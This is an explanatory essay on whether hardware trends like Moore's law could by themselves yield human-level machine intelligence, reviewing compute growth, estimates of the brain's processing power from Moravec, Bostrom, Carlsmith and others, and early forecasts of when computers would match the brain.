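# Could Moore's law alone produce human-level machine intelligence?

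## What it means to say that faster computers are enough

Since at least the 1970s, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued that machines will reach human-level intelligence at about the time when computers match the brain's processing power. Human-level intelligence here means the ability to do essentially every intellectual task that people can do. The argument appeals to forecasters because they can try to estimate how much computing a brain does and how quickly computing gets cheaper, whereas nobody knows how to predict the date of a scientific discovery. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's processing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), extended the trend in computer prices, and predicted that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s. He reported that many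 long-time AI researchers thought a few centuries more believable.

The trend behind such forecasts is usually called Moore's law. Whether it alone could produce human-level machine intelligence depends a good deal on what counts as Moore's law and what "alone" means.

### Moore's law and the trends that go by its name

Gordon Moore's original point was about manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components, such as transistors, on one chip makes each component cheaper because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, however, crowded chips fail more often in production and the cost per component rises again, so at any given time there is a number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw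 no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on a line through only five points from the years 1959 to 1964.

The forecast held, and ten years later Moore analysed the sources of the growth to judge whether it could last. Sixteen annual doublings since the first planar transistor in 1959 had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Little waste remained, so he allowed this source only another factor of four and concluded that the doubling time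 might stretch to two years by the end of the decade. The *Press Kit* from Intel, which Moore co-founded, still defines the law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years with minimal rise in cost. The law is an observation about an industry, and partly a target that the industry set itself.

Both trends in the definition have since weakened. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC plans its A14 manufacturing process for 2028, and SemiWiki reports that it will fit only about 1.2 times as much logic into a given area as the company's N2 process. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the price of a transistor was nearly flat for several manufacturing generations and is now rising in the newest ones.

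Price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, is a different quantity with a longer history. Moravec's series begins in 1900 with mechanical calculators, and it shows a thousandfold gain by 1940, before anyone had made a transistor at all. Nor need it stop when transistors stop getting cheaper, since designers can arrange the same transistors to do more of a particular kind of work. A third quantity is total spending on chips. A fourth is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making an AI model. Side by side, Moore's 1975 pace and the recent rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, look like this:

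| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, at Moore's 1975 pace | 1.41× |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |

Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar is rough, because it is derived from estimated sales and the peak speeds on specification sheets. Its 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year. Still, multiplying the 3.5-fold annual growth in budgets by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, which accounts for the growth in training compute. Most of that growth comes from budgets. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. On a fixed budget, chips that improve by 49% a year would take about 23 years to deliver the same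 increase.

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His date therefore depends on price-performance with spending held down, but spending has since risen faster than any other factor. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result, and the rates in the table don't include this effect.

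### Running a mind and training one

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas. A network takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text. Its first layer multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The multipliers are called parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

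The parameters begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, moves each parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with more examples. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Lu (2017), in *AI, native supercomputing and the revival of Moore's Law*, describes the result as intelligence that a system acquires from data rather than from a programmer's code. The computation consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so one can measure it by counting operations.

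Forecasters can easily confuse two requirements. Running a finished network requires a certain speed, in operations per second, while training it requires a total number of operations, however long they take. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is a speed. He was aware of the difference, and pointed out that the speech programs of the 1990s had taken months or years to train, although every customer's copy came already trained. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into each robot.

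Even so, the gap between the two requirements is far wider than that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's language model, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A machine with Moravec's brain-equivalent speed does 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If each instruction counts as one operation, that machine would need 5×10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 years, to train Grok 4, and his factory supercomputer would need about 160 years. A computer can therefore be as fast as a brain and still have no practical way to learn what a brain knows.

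A human-level machine may not need so much training, since people evidently do not. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called this a puzzle in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, because models learn from trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words. He tentatively suggests that training corresponds to something between a person's learning and the evolution of the species, since a brain starts with much of its structure in place, whereas a network starts as random numbers. If he is right, an estimate of how fast the brain runs omits a large part of the computation that went into producing one.

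### Three versions of the claim

In a January 2016 post about AI, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that some people believe AIs that surpass human intelligence will naturally follow as Moore's law continues and computing gets cheaper. He called this incorrect, and CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence* (2016) quoted his reason: "We fundamentally do not understand how general learning works."

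The view he rejected, which may be called *hardware alone*, is that enough computing power yields intelligence with no new ideas. The science-fiction writer William Hertling replied that he knew of no informed person who believes this. He said that people who cite Moore's law believe instead that faster computers make AI possible in the way that stronger engines made flight possible. In his account, the Wright brothers flew when they did because engines had become light and powerful enough, and if they had failed, someone else would have succeeded within a few years.

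Hertling is nearly right about the lack of defenders. The closest early one is the young Moravec, who asserted in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that computers, a million times weaker than intelligent nervous systems, were too slow to run them. He too used the aircraft analogy: "With enough power anything will fly." John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the sentence about brute force was "simply false". McCarthy thought the ideas of the time might fall short even with a billion times the processing power, while existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. If so, extra power would be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, though he granted that the shortest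 path might well include it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec later answered people who think the hardware is already adequate, saying that this may be plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

But even in 1976, Moravec called power an essential ingredient, not the only one. He expected fast machines to help researchers find the new ideas they still needed, by letting them try out rival schemes and compare them by experiment. Amodei's present view is similar. His "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" holds that clever techniques matter very little and about seven things matter a lot, including raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as the system grows. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that cheaper chips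 would have been enough, because chips don't supply the data or the objective.

A more defensible position is that hardware determines when human-level AI arrives. People still have to find the methods, but they find them at about the time when machines become fast enough to make them work. Moravec proposed this in 1998. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, the typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS available, because falling prices were used to give more researchers cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the available power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and abilities that had long seemed out of reach began to appear. His example of programs that read printed text suggests how extra speed might produce new abilities by changing which method is worth using. At 10 MIPS, engineers designed detectors for parts of letters by hand; past 100 MIPS, it became practical to let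 the program learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. The history fits the thesis, but it cannot separate the effect of faster machines from that of thirty years of accumulated ideas.

Hertling takes a similar view. He divides those who share it into people who would copy the brain in a simulation without fully understanding it and people who expect engineers to invent their own techniques that need roughly as much computing as the brain does. Both groups treat the brain's processing power as a threshold. His analogy with flight has the same weakness that Zuckerberg had raised. Hertling says the principles of aerodynamics were well understood by the time the engines arrived, but he concedes that nobody understands how general learning works. Hardware sets the date of human-level machine intelligence only if that understanding comes along with the machines.

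The weakest claim is that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and people who accept it can still disagree widely about timing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is well known for extrapolating hardware trends, makes this claim in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubles only every six years or so, against about one year for the price-performance of processors. He expected brain research to supply the missing methods, with detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds the same concession in his best-known book, but notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain grows exponentially without showing, in years, that it will keep up with the hardware. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started from the same premise and reached the opposite forecast. AI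 Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs his argument that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, because it needs software as well as hardware and the software depends on slow scientific work.

Different evidence bears on each version. Brain-scale chips and simulations are the closest to a direct test of *hardware alone*, because their builders supply the scale without a complete theory of learning. Estimates of the brain's computation, and the record of forecasts based on them, bear on whether *hardware sets the date*. The history of AI and experiments that vary computing power and method separately are also relevant, because they can show whether better methods follow from faster machines or contribute independently. For *hardware is necessary but not sufficient*, the physics of chips bears on whether the necessary computing power is achievable, and learning theory bears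 on what else a machine would need. Surveys show how much weight experts give to hardware.

### Two objections

The efficiency objection holds that the wrong kind of computer is getting cheaper. A brain keeps memory and processing together, whereas a conventional computer stores data in one place, works on it in another, and spends time and energy moving data between them and decoding one instruction after another. Shrinking transistors used to make up for this waste, because each generation was also faster and used less energy. Lu dates the end of this pattern to 2005. Transistors kept doubling in number, but their speed and energy efficiency no longer improved at the old rate, and memory fell further and further behind logic. By his figures, after two generations of shrinking, a chip with many processing cores has room for four times as many cores but the power to run only half of them.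 After a third generation it has room for eight times as many but can run only a quarter, so it does no more work than before. If so, Moore's law could continue while the computation that a given amount of power buys hardly rose, and conventional machines would permanently fall short of what a brain does with so little power.

The dimensionality objection would apply even to a perfectly efficient computer. Suppose a machine has to learn an arbitrary rule connecting some input variables to an answer, and each variable can take ten values. Three variables give 1,000 possible cases, and 100 variables give 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because the rule is arbitrary, the machine cannot infer anything about one case from its neighbours, so it needs examples of practically all of them. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.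 A modest photograph has many thousands of variables, and the situations a person copes with in a day have more. A hardware trend does very little against this growth, because each additional variable multiplies the work by ten, and a capacity that doubles every two years takes between six and seven years to grow tenfold.

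## How much computing a human brain does

A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along an outgoing fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain contains about 100 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. It does not add or multiply numbers as a computer does, so stating its power in operations per second requires choosing a way to convert brain activity into computer operations. Some researchers start with the computing a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scale up to the whole. Others count the signals that pass through synapses and assign each one a number of operations. The estimates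 run from about 10¹² operations per second to more than 10²¹. A few assumptions account for nearly all of this billionfold range.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec derived his 100 million MIPS from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood its function better than that of most brain tissue, and robot builders had written programs that did something similar. Each of the roughly one million nerve fibres leading out of the retina signals a difference in light intensity within a small patch of the image, or a change over time, so the retina in effect makes a million detections of edges and motion per image. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million per image. The retina seems to handle about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,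 which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace (2015) converted this into about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part), a change much smaller than the uncertainties in the derivation.

The multiplier of 100,000 comes from comparing the sizes of the retina and the brain. By Moravec's count, the retina has 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total, so comparing neurons would have given him 10¹² instructions per second instead of 10¹⁴. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews estimates of this kind for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reports that comparisons by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use give multipliers from 10³ to 10⁶.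 Multiplying the same 1,000 MIPS by these gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can also anticipate movement, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Applying the same multipliers gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these results little weight because he is unsure how the networks would scale up to a million output cells, and because they may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

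Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips to examine moves as fast as a general-purpose machine could at 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain performed 10¹⁷ operations per second, Kasparov would have been using about 1/30,000 of it, and the match does not rule that out.

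Scaling up from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, gives a much lower number. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a computer could keep pace at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Taken at face value, these figures imply only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the networks sort small pictures into only 1,000 categories and make mistakes that people don't make. Any such estimate depends on how much of a region's work the program does, which is hard to judge because nobody has a full list of that work.

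### Counting signals at synapses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals at its synapses. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He considered this close to an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a program could replace such a group with something simpler.

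Bostrom used this redundancy to explain why Moravec's figure was 1,000 times lower. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS is 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, and Moravec granted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom saw no reason why such shortcuts should work better for the retina than for the rest of the brain. If anything, he expected the retina to be less redundant, because evolution has presumably optimised a simple, low-level task more successfully. He added that engineers might not discover the shortcuts until after they had built a human-level machine without them.

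Ray Kurzweil has used both approaches, and his figures alone span five orders of magnitude. Scaling up from programs that locate sounds gave him 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave him 10¹⁵. Grace quotes 10¹⁶ as the figure he believed sufficient to reproduce human intelligence. His allowance for copying an individual personality was 10¹⁹. Carlsmith collects these and many other estimates, among them a lower bound by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, and adds his own. The synapse counts all have the same form, a product of three factors:

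| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5×10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5×10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, to copy a personality | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6×10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

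The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the firing rate matters more. Replacing Bostrom's firing rates with Carlsmith's would lower Bostrom's estimate from 2.5×10¹⁷ to between 2.5×10¹⁴ and 2.5×10¹⁵, which removes most of his disagreement with Moravec. The evidence favours the lower rates. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10, and these may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The brain's energy supply also limits the rate. In a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith relies on, Peter Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found that sustaining an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Bostrom himself remarked that his inputs looked too high rather than too low.

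The number of operations needed to simulate each signal depends on how the signal is modelled. The lowest count is one operation, in which the computer adds the strength of the synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. Sarpeshkar's larger figure accounts for the gradual opening and closing of channels in the receiving cell, which spreads the effect of a spike over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal to cover this and anything he may have missed.

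All of these products assume that a synapse needs no computing while no signal is passing through it. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every tick of a clock. At one tick per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, between 1,000 and 10,000 times the number of signals that Carlsmith counts. The choice of model also affects how much computing it takes to determine whether a neuron fires. A simple model that sums the inputs and fires at a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

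### How much detail is enough

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, which means to run a working copy of it, at many different levels of detail. Carlsmith and Grace report these entries from their table:

| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of whole populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
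| Electrical processes within each neuron | 10²² |
| The cell's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation, and most thought an emulation would need a level of detail between spikes and cell chemistry. Estimates of the computing required vary by a factor of ten million across that range. The participants were also an unusual group, and emulation is a demanding goal, since a machine could match a person's abilities without copying how a particular brain produces them.

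Carlsmith therefore asked the narrower question of how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task a brain can. He compared himself to someone who wants to know how many bricks it will take to build a bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He puts most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms, which uses the synapse counts above and allows for learning and other kinds of signalling. This method gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex gave the results already described.

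Carlsmith used physics to estimate an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so the brain's energy supply limits how many irreversible operations it can perform. Sandberg calculated this limit at roughly 10²² per second. It does not strictly apply to FLOP/s, because the brain could in theory use a process that erases few bits but takes many FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

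His fourth method uses communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain manages 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. The computers that AI Impacts examined delivered about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, so a computer that matched the brain's capacity for communication would typically perform about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate is a useful, partly independent check, but it assumes that brains balance communication and calculation in the same proportion as supercomputers do, and Carlsmith did not vet it.

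Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. These probabilities are one person's judgments. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Neurons that work like networks

The synapse counts mostly treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. But the dendrites that carry these inputs to the cell body also process them. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other, and a branch can produce electrical spikes of its own. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, a common type in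 the cortex, took an artificial network with two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. This is the earliest relevant result in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of such findings. More recent experiments suggest that some dendrites can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a device that only adds its inputs and compares the total to a threshold cannot do.

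The brain's total could be far higher if each neuron is itself a network. Carlsmith reviews a 2015 estimate by Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, who included the computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron may perform and arrived at 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s. That is about 10¹⁰ operations per second for each of 100 billion neurons, ten million times what Moravec allowed. Dettmers had to guess many more inputs than Bostrom did, because his calculation needs the number and arrangement of the dendrites as well as the number of synapses.

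Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) later got a similar result from a simulated neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, they tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cell. A network with a single hidden unit learned to reproduce a textbook neuron, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. They then fed random patterns of spikes to a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell and trained networks to predict its response at each millisecond. Simpler networks failed, and a good fit took seven layers with 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre at the Hebrew University, puts the equivalent of the cell at 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons.

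Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, a type of channel found at many synapses. The current through it depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect, and lasts for tens of milliseconds. Inputs therefore interact across space and time. When they removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ such cells, the total is 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, about twice Dettmers's figure and 20 million times Moravec's. Carlsmith says dendritic computation is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing a neuron's firing decisions require.

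### Imitating a neuron and doing its work

How large a network must be to imitate a neuron depends on how well its design suits the task. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the performance of Beniaguev's network had almost stopped improving by the fourth layer. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) reduced the size much further by using a different design to imitate the same model cell. Their design keeps about 20 internal quantities that fade at different rates, much as charge and chemicals do in a real cell, and uses a small network to update them when new input arrives. It matched the accuracy of the seven-layer network with about 53,000 parameters instead of 10 million, and a version that first groups neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

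If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, these designs would reduce the total for the brain from 2×10²¹ FLOP/s to about 10¹⁹ and 1.6×10¹⁸. Choosing a better network to imitate the same cell thus cut the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000. Even the lower figure is about sixteen times the top of Carlsmith's main range, so the result weakens the case for very high estimates but does not refute it. Both groups also imitated a simulated neuron. Nobody can yet measure how a living neuron responds to the full pattern of signals arriving at its thousands of synapses, so a real neuron could be harder or easier to imitate than the simulated one.

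Even knowing exactly how much computing it takes to imitate a neuron would not settle how much useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the question directly by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, its complexity would clearly be worth a great deal of computation. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that it would.

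Studies of small neural circuits give some support to the view that a program can leave out most of the biology. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control its muscles, and simulations produced nearly the same rhythm even when the neurons had very different properties. In locusts, the elaborate electrical behaviour of a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appears to carry out a multiplication, which a computer can do in one step. Eve Marder, who studies the crustacean circuit, cautioned Carlsmith that its biological details also help it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture. Researchers may also have succeeded mainly in simplifying circuits that happen to be simple.

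Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, argued that the shape of a dendrite limits how many operations its computations can require. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold, takes ten. A neuron that adds all its inputs and applies one threshold needs 1,010 operations. If ten branches first add up 100 inputs each and apply their own thresholds, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more such steps than it has inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold. The argument holds if the computer processes every input at every time step. If it handles synapses only when signals arrive but has to recompute the branches a thousand times a second, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the computing required by a similar factor.

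Researchers can now study the value of complex neurons without imitating any particular cell. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses whole networks built from the units that Spieler and colleagues designed. It varies the number of internal memories per neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and then does the reverse. Such experiments can show how many simple neurons it takes to match one complex neuron on a real task, which is closer to what a forecaster needs than the amount of computing needed to copy its every spike.

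Recent estimates have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says that the question has "no canonical answer". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. For emulations, which have to reproduce more than performance, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from Sandberg and Bostrom's work. About 10¹⁵ is a reasonable central guess for performance alone, but few people who have looked at the evidence would be surprised if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

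### Memory, method and learning

A computer would also need enough memory to hold what the brain knows. Moravec assumed that the brain stores most of its memories as the strengths of its synapses and that each synapse holds about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, this comes to 100 million megabytes, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He was struck that his figures for the brain had the same ratio of memory to speed that computers had kept throughout their history, about one megabyte per MIPS. But one byte per synapse was a convenient guess, and estimates that Carlsmith cites run from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that range gives 3×10¹² to 6×10¹⁴ bytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* rounds up to 10¹⁵ bytes, although it misreports the 4.7 bits as 4.7 distinguishable strengths, when 4.7 bits would distinguish about 26.

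Bostrom expected speed to be harder to supply than memory, because he thought each synapse took one byte to store but handled 100 signals a second. At Carlsmith's rates, a synapse handles at most one signal a second. On the lowest estimate, one operation per signal, a machine would therefore need at least as many bytes of memory as operations per second. It would also have to move those bytes to the processor in time. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and fast enough connections, so he warns that his figures do not show which actual computers could match a brain.

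Estimates of the brain's computing do not show how to program a machine with human-level intelligence. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of his main range of estimates for the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that speed alone may not help much. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the difficulty of understanding such systems by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor that they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out from them how the chip processes information.

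All of the estimates describe a brain that has already learned, so they leave out the computing needed for training. Carlsmith reports that training the image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about a billion times as many operations as classifying one picture. This ratio differs from system to system, so estimating a training requirement from the speed of the finished brain takes further assumptions, which Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra later tried to supply. Adding up a brain's operations over a lifetime does not solve the problem either. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ operations in that time, and one running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s about 10²⁶. Both totals are below the estimated 5×10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

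## Forecasts that computers would match the brain by about 2020

Forecasting when computer hardware will match the brain requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, a trend in the speed or price of computers, and a guess at how much someone will pay for one. Forecasting human-level intelligence also requires an assumption about how soon the software will follow. Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil made both kinds of forecast, and most of their hardware dates have now passed.

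### Moravec's changing dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his forecasts had changed over thirty years. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about 10¹² operations per second, by comparing the switching in its cells with the switching in computer circuits. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, and Intel had begun to make a whole computer on one chip. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could connect a million such chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for this. He then thought that the kind of effort nuclear weapons laboratories put into their computers could supply the power in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he asked instead when enough power would become cheap. He now estimated the brain's speed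 at 10¹³ operations per second, based on the retina, and projected from the price trend that a computer of that speed would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030.

In the 1990s Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His predicted date hardly changed, because computers were getting cheaper faster than before. He wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers would be "more than powerful enough" within a decade, and that home computers would have the same power before 2030. Since 1974 his estimate for the brain had risen a hundredfold, while the budget he thought realistic had fallen more than a millionfold, from billions of dollars to $1,000. Most of the shift in his forecast from the 1980s to the 2020s therefore came from the smaller budget he assumed.

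Moravec always allowed more time for intelligence itself. In 1998 he expected machines to match people at everything, including movement and social skills, within another half century, and Moravec (2003) again gave a date before 2050. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he forecast a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also wrote that a typical personal computer was still 10,000 times too slow, and that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years.

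Grace reads this as a postponement and attributes it to a remark by Moravec that reductions in cost had abated since 1990. In context, Moravec was only describing how robot builders had switched from buying cheaper computers to buying faster ones. But he does seem to have assumed slower progress than before. A 10,000-fold gain takes about 13 doublings, so 20 to 30 years allows 18 to 27 months for each, whereas in 1998 he had seen computers doubling in speed every 12 months. The slower growth in his own figures may explain why. AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, and a $1,099 laptop had about 10,000 MIPS in 2008, a 20-fold gain in a decade. Yearly doubling would have produced a thousandfold gain.

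### Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. At that rate, the fastest supercomputers would match Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's own upper estimate, 10¹⁷, in about 2015 or 2024. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use comparable machines.

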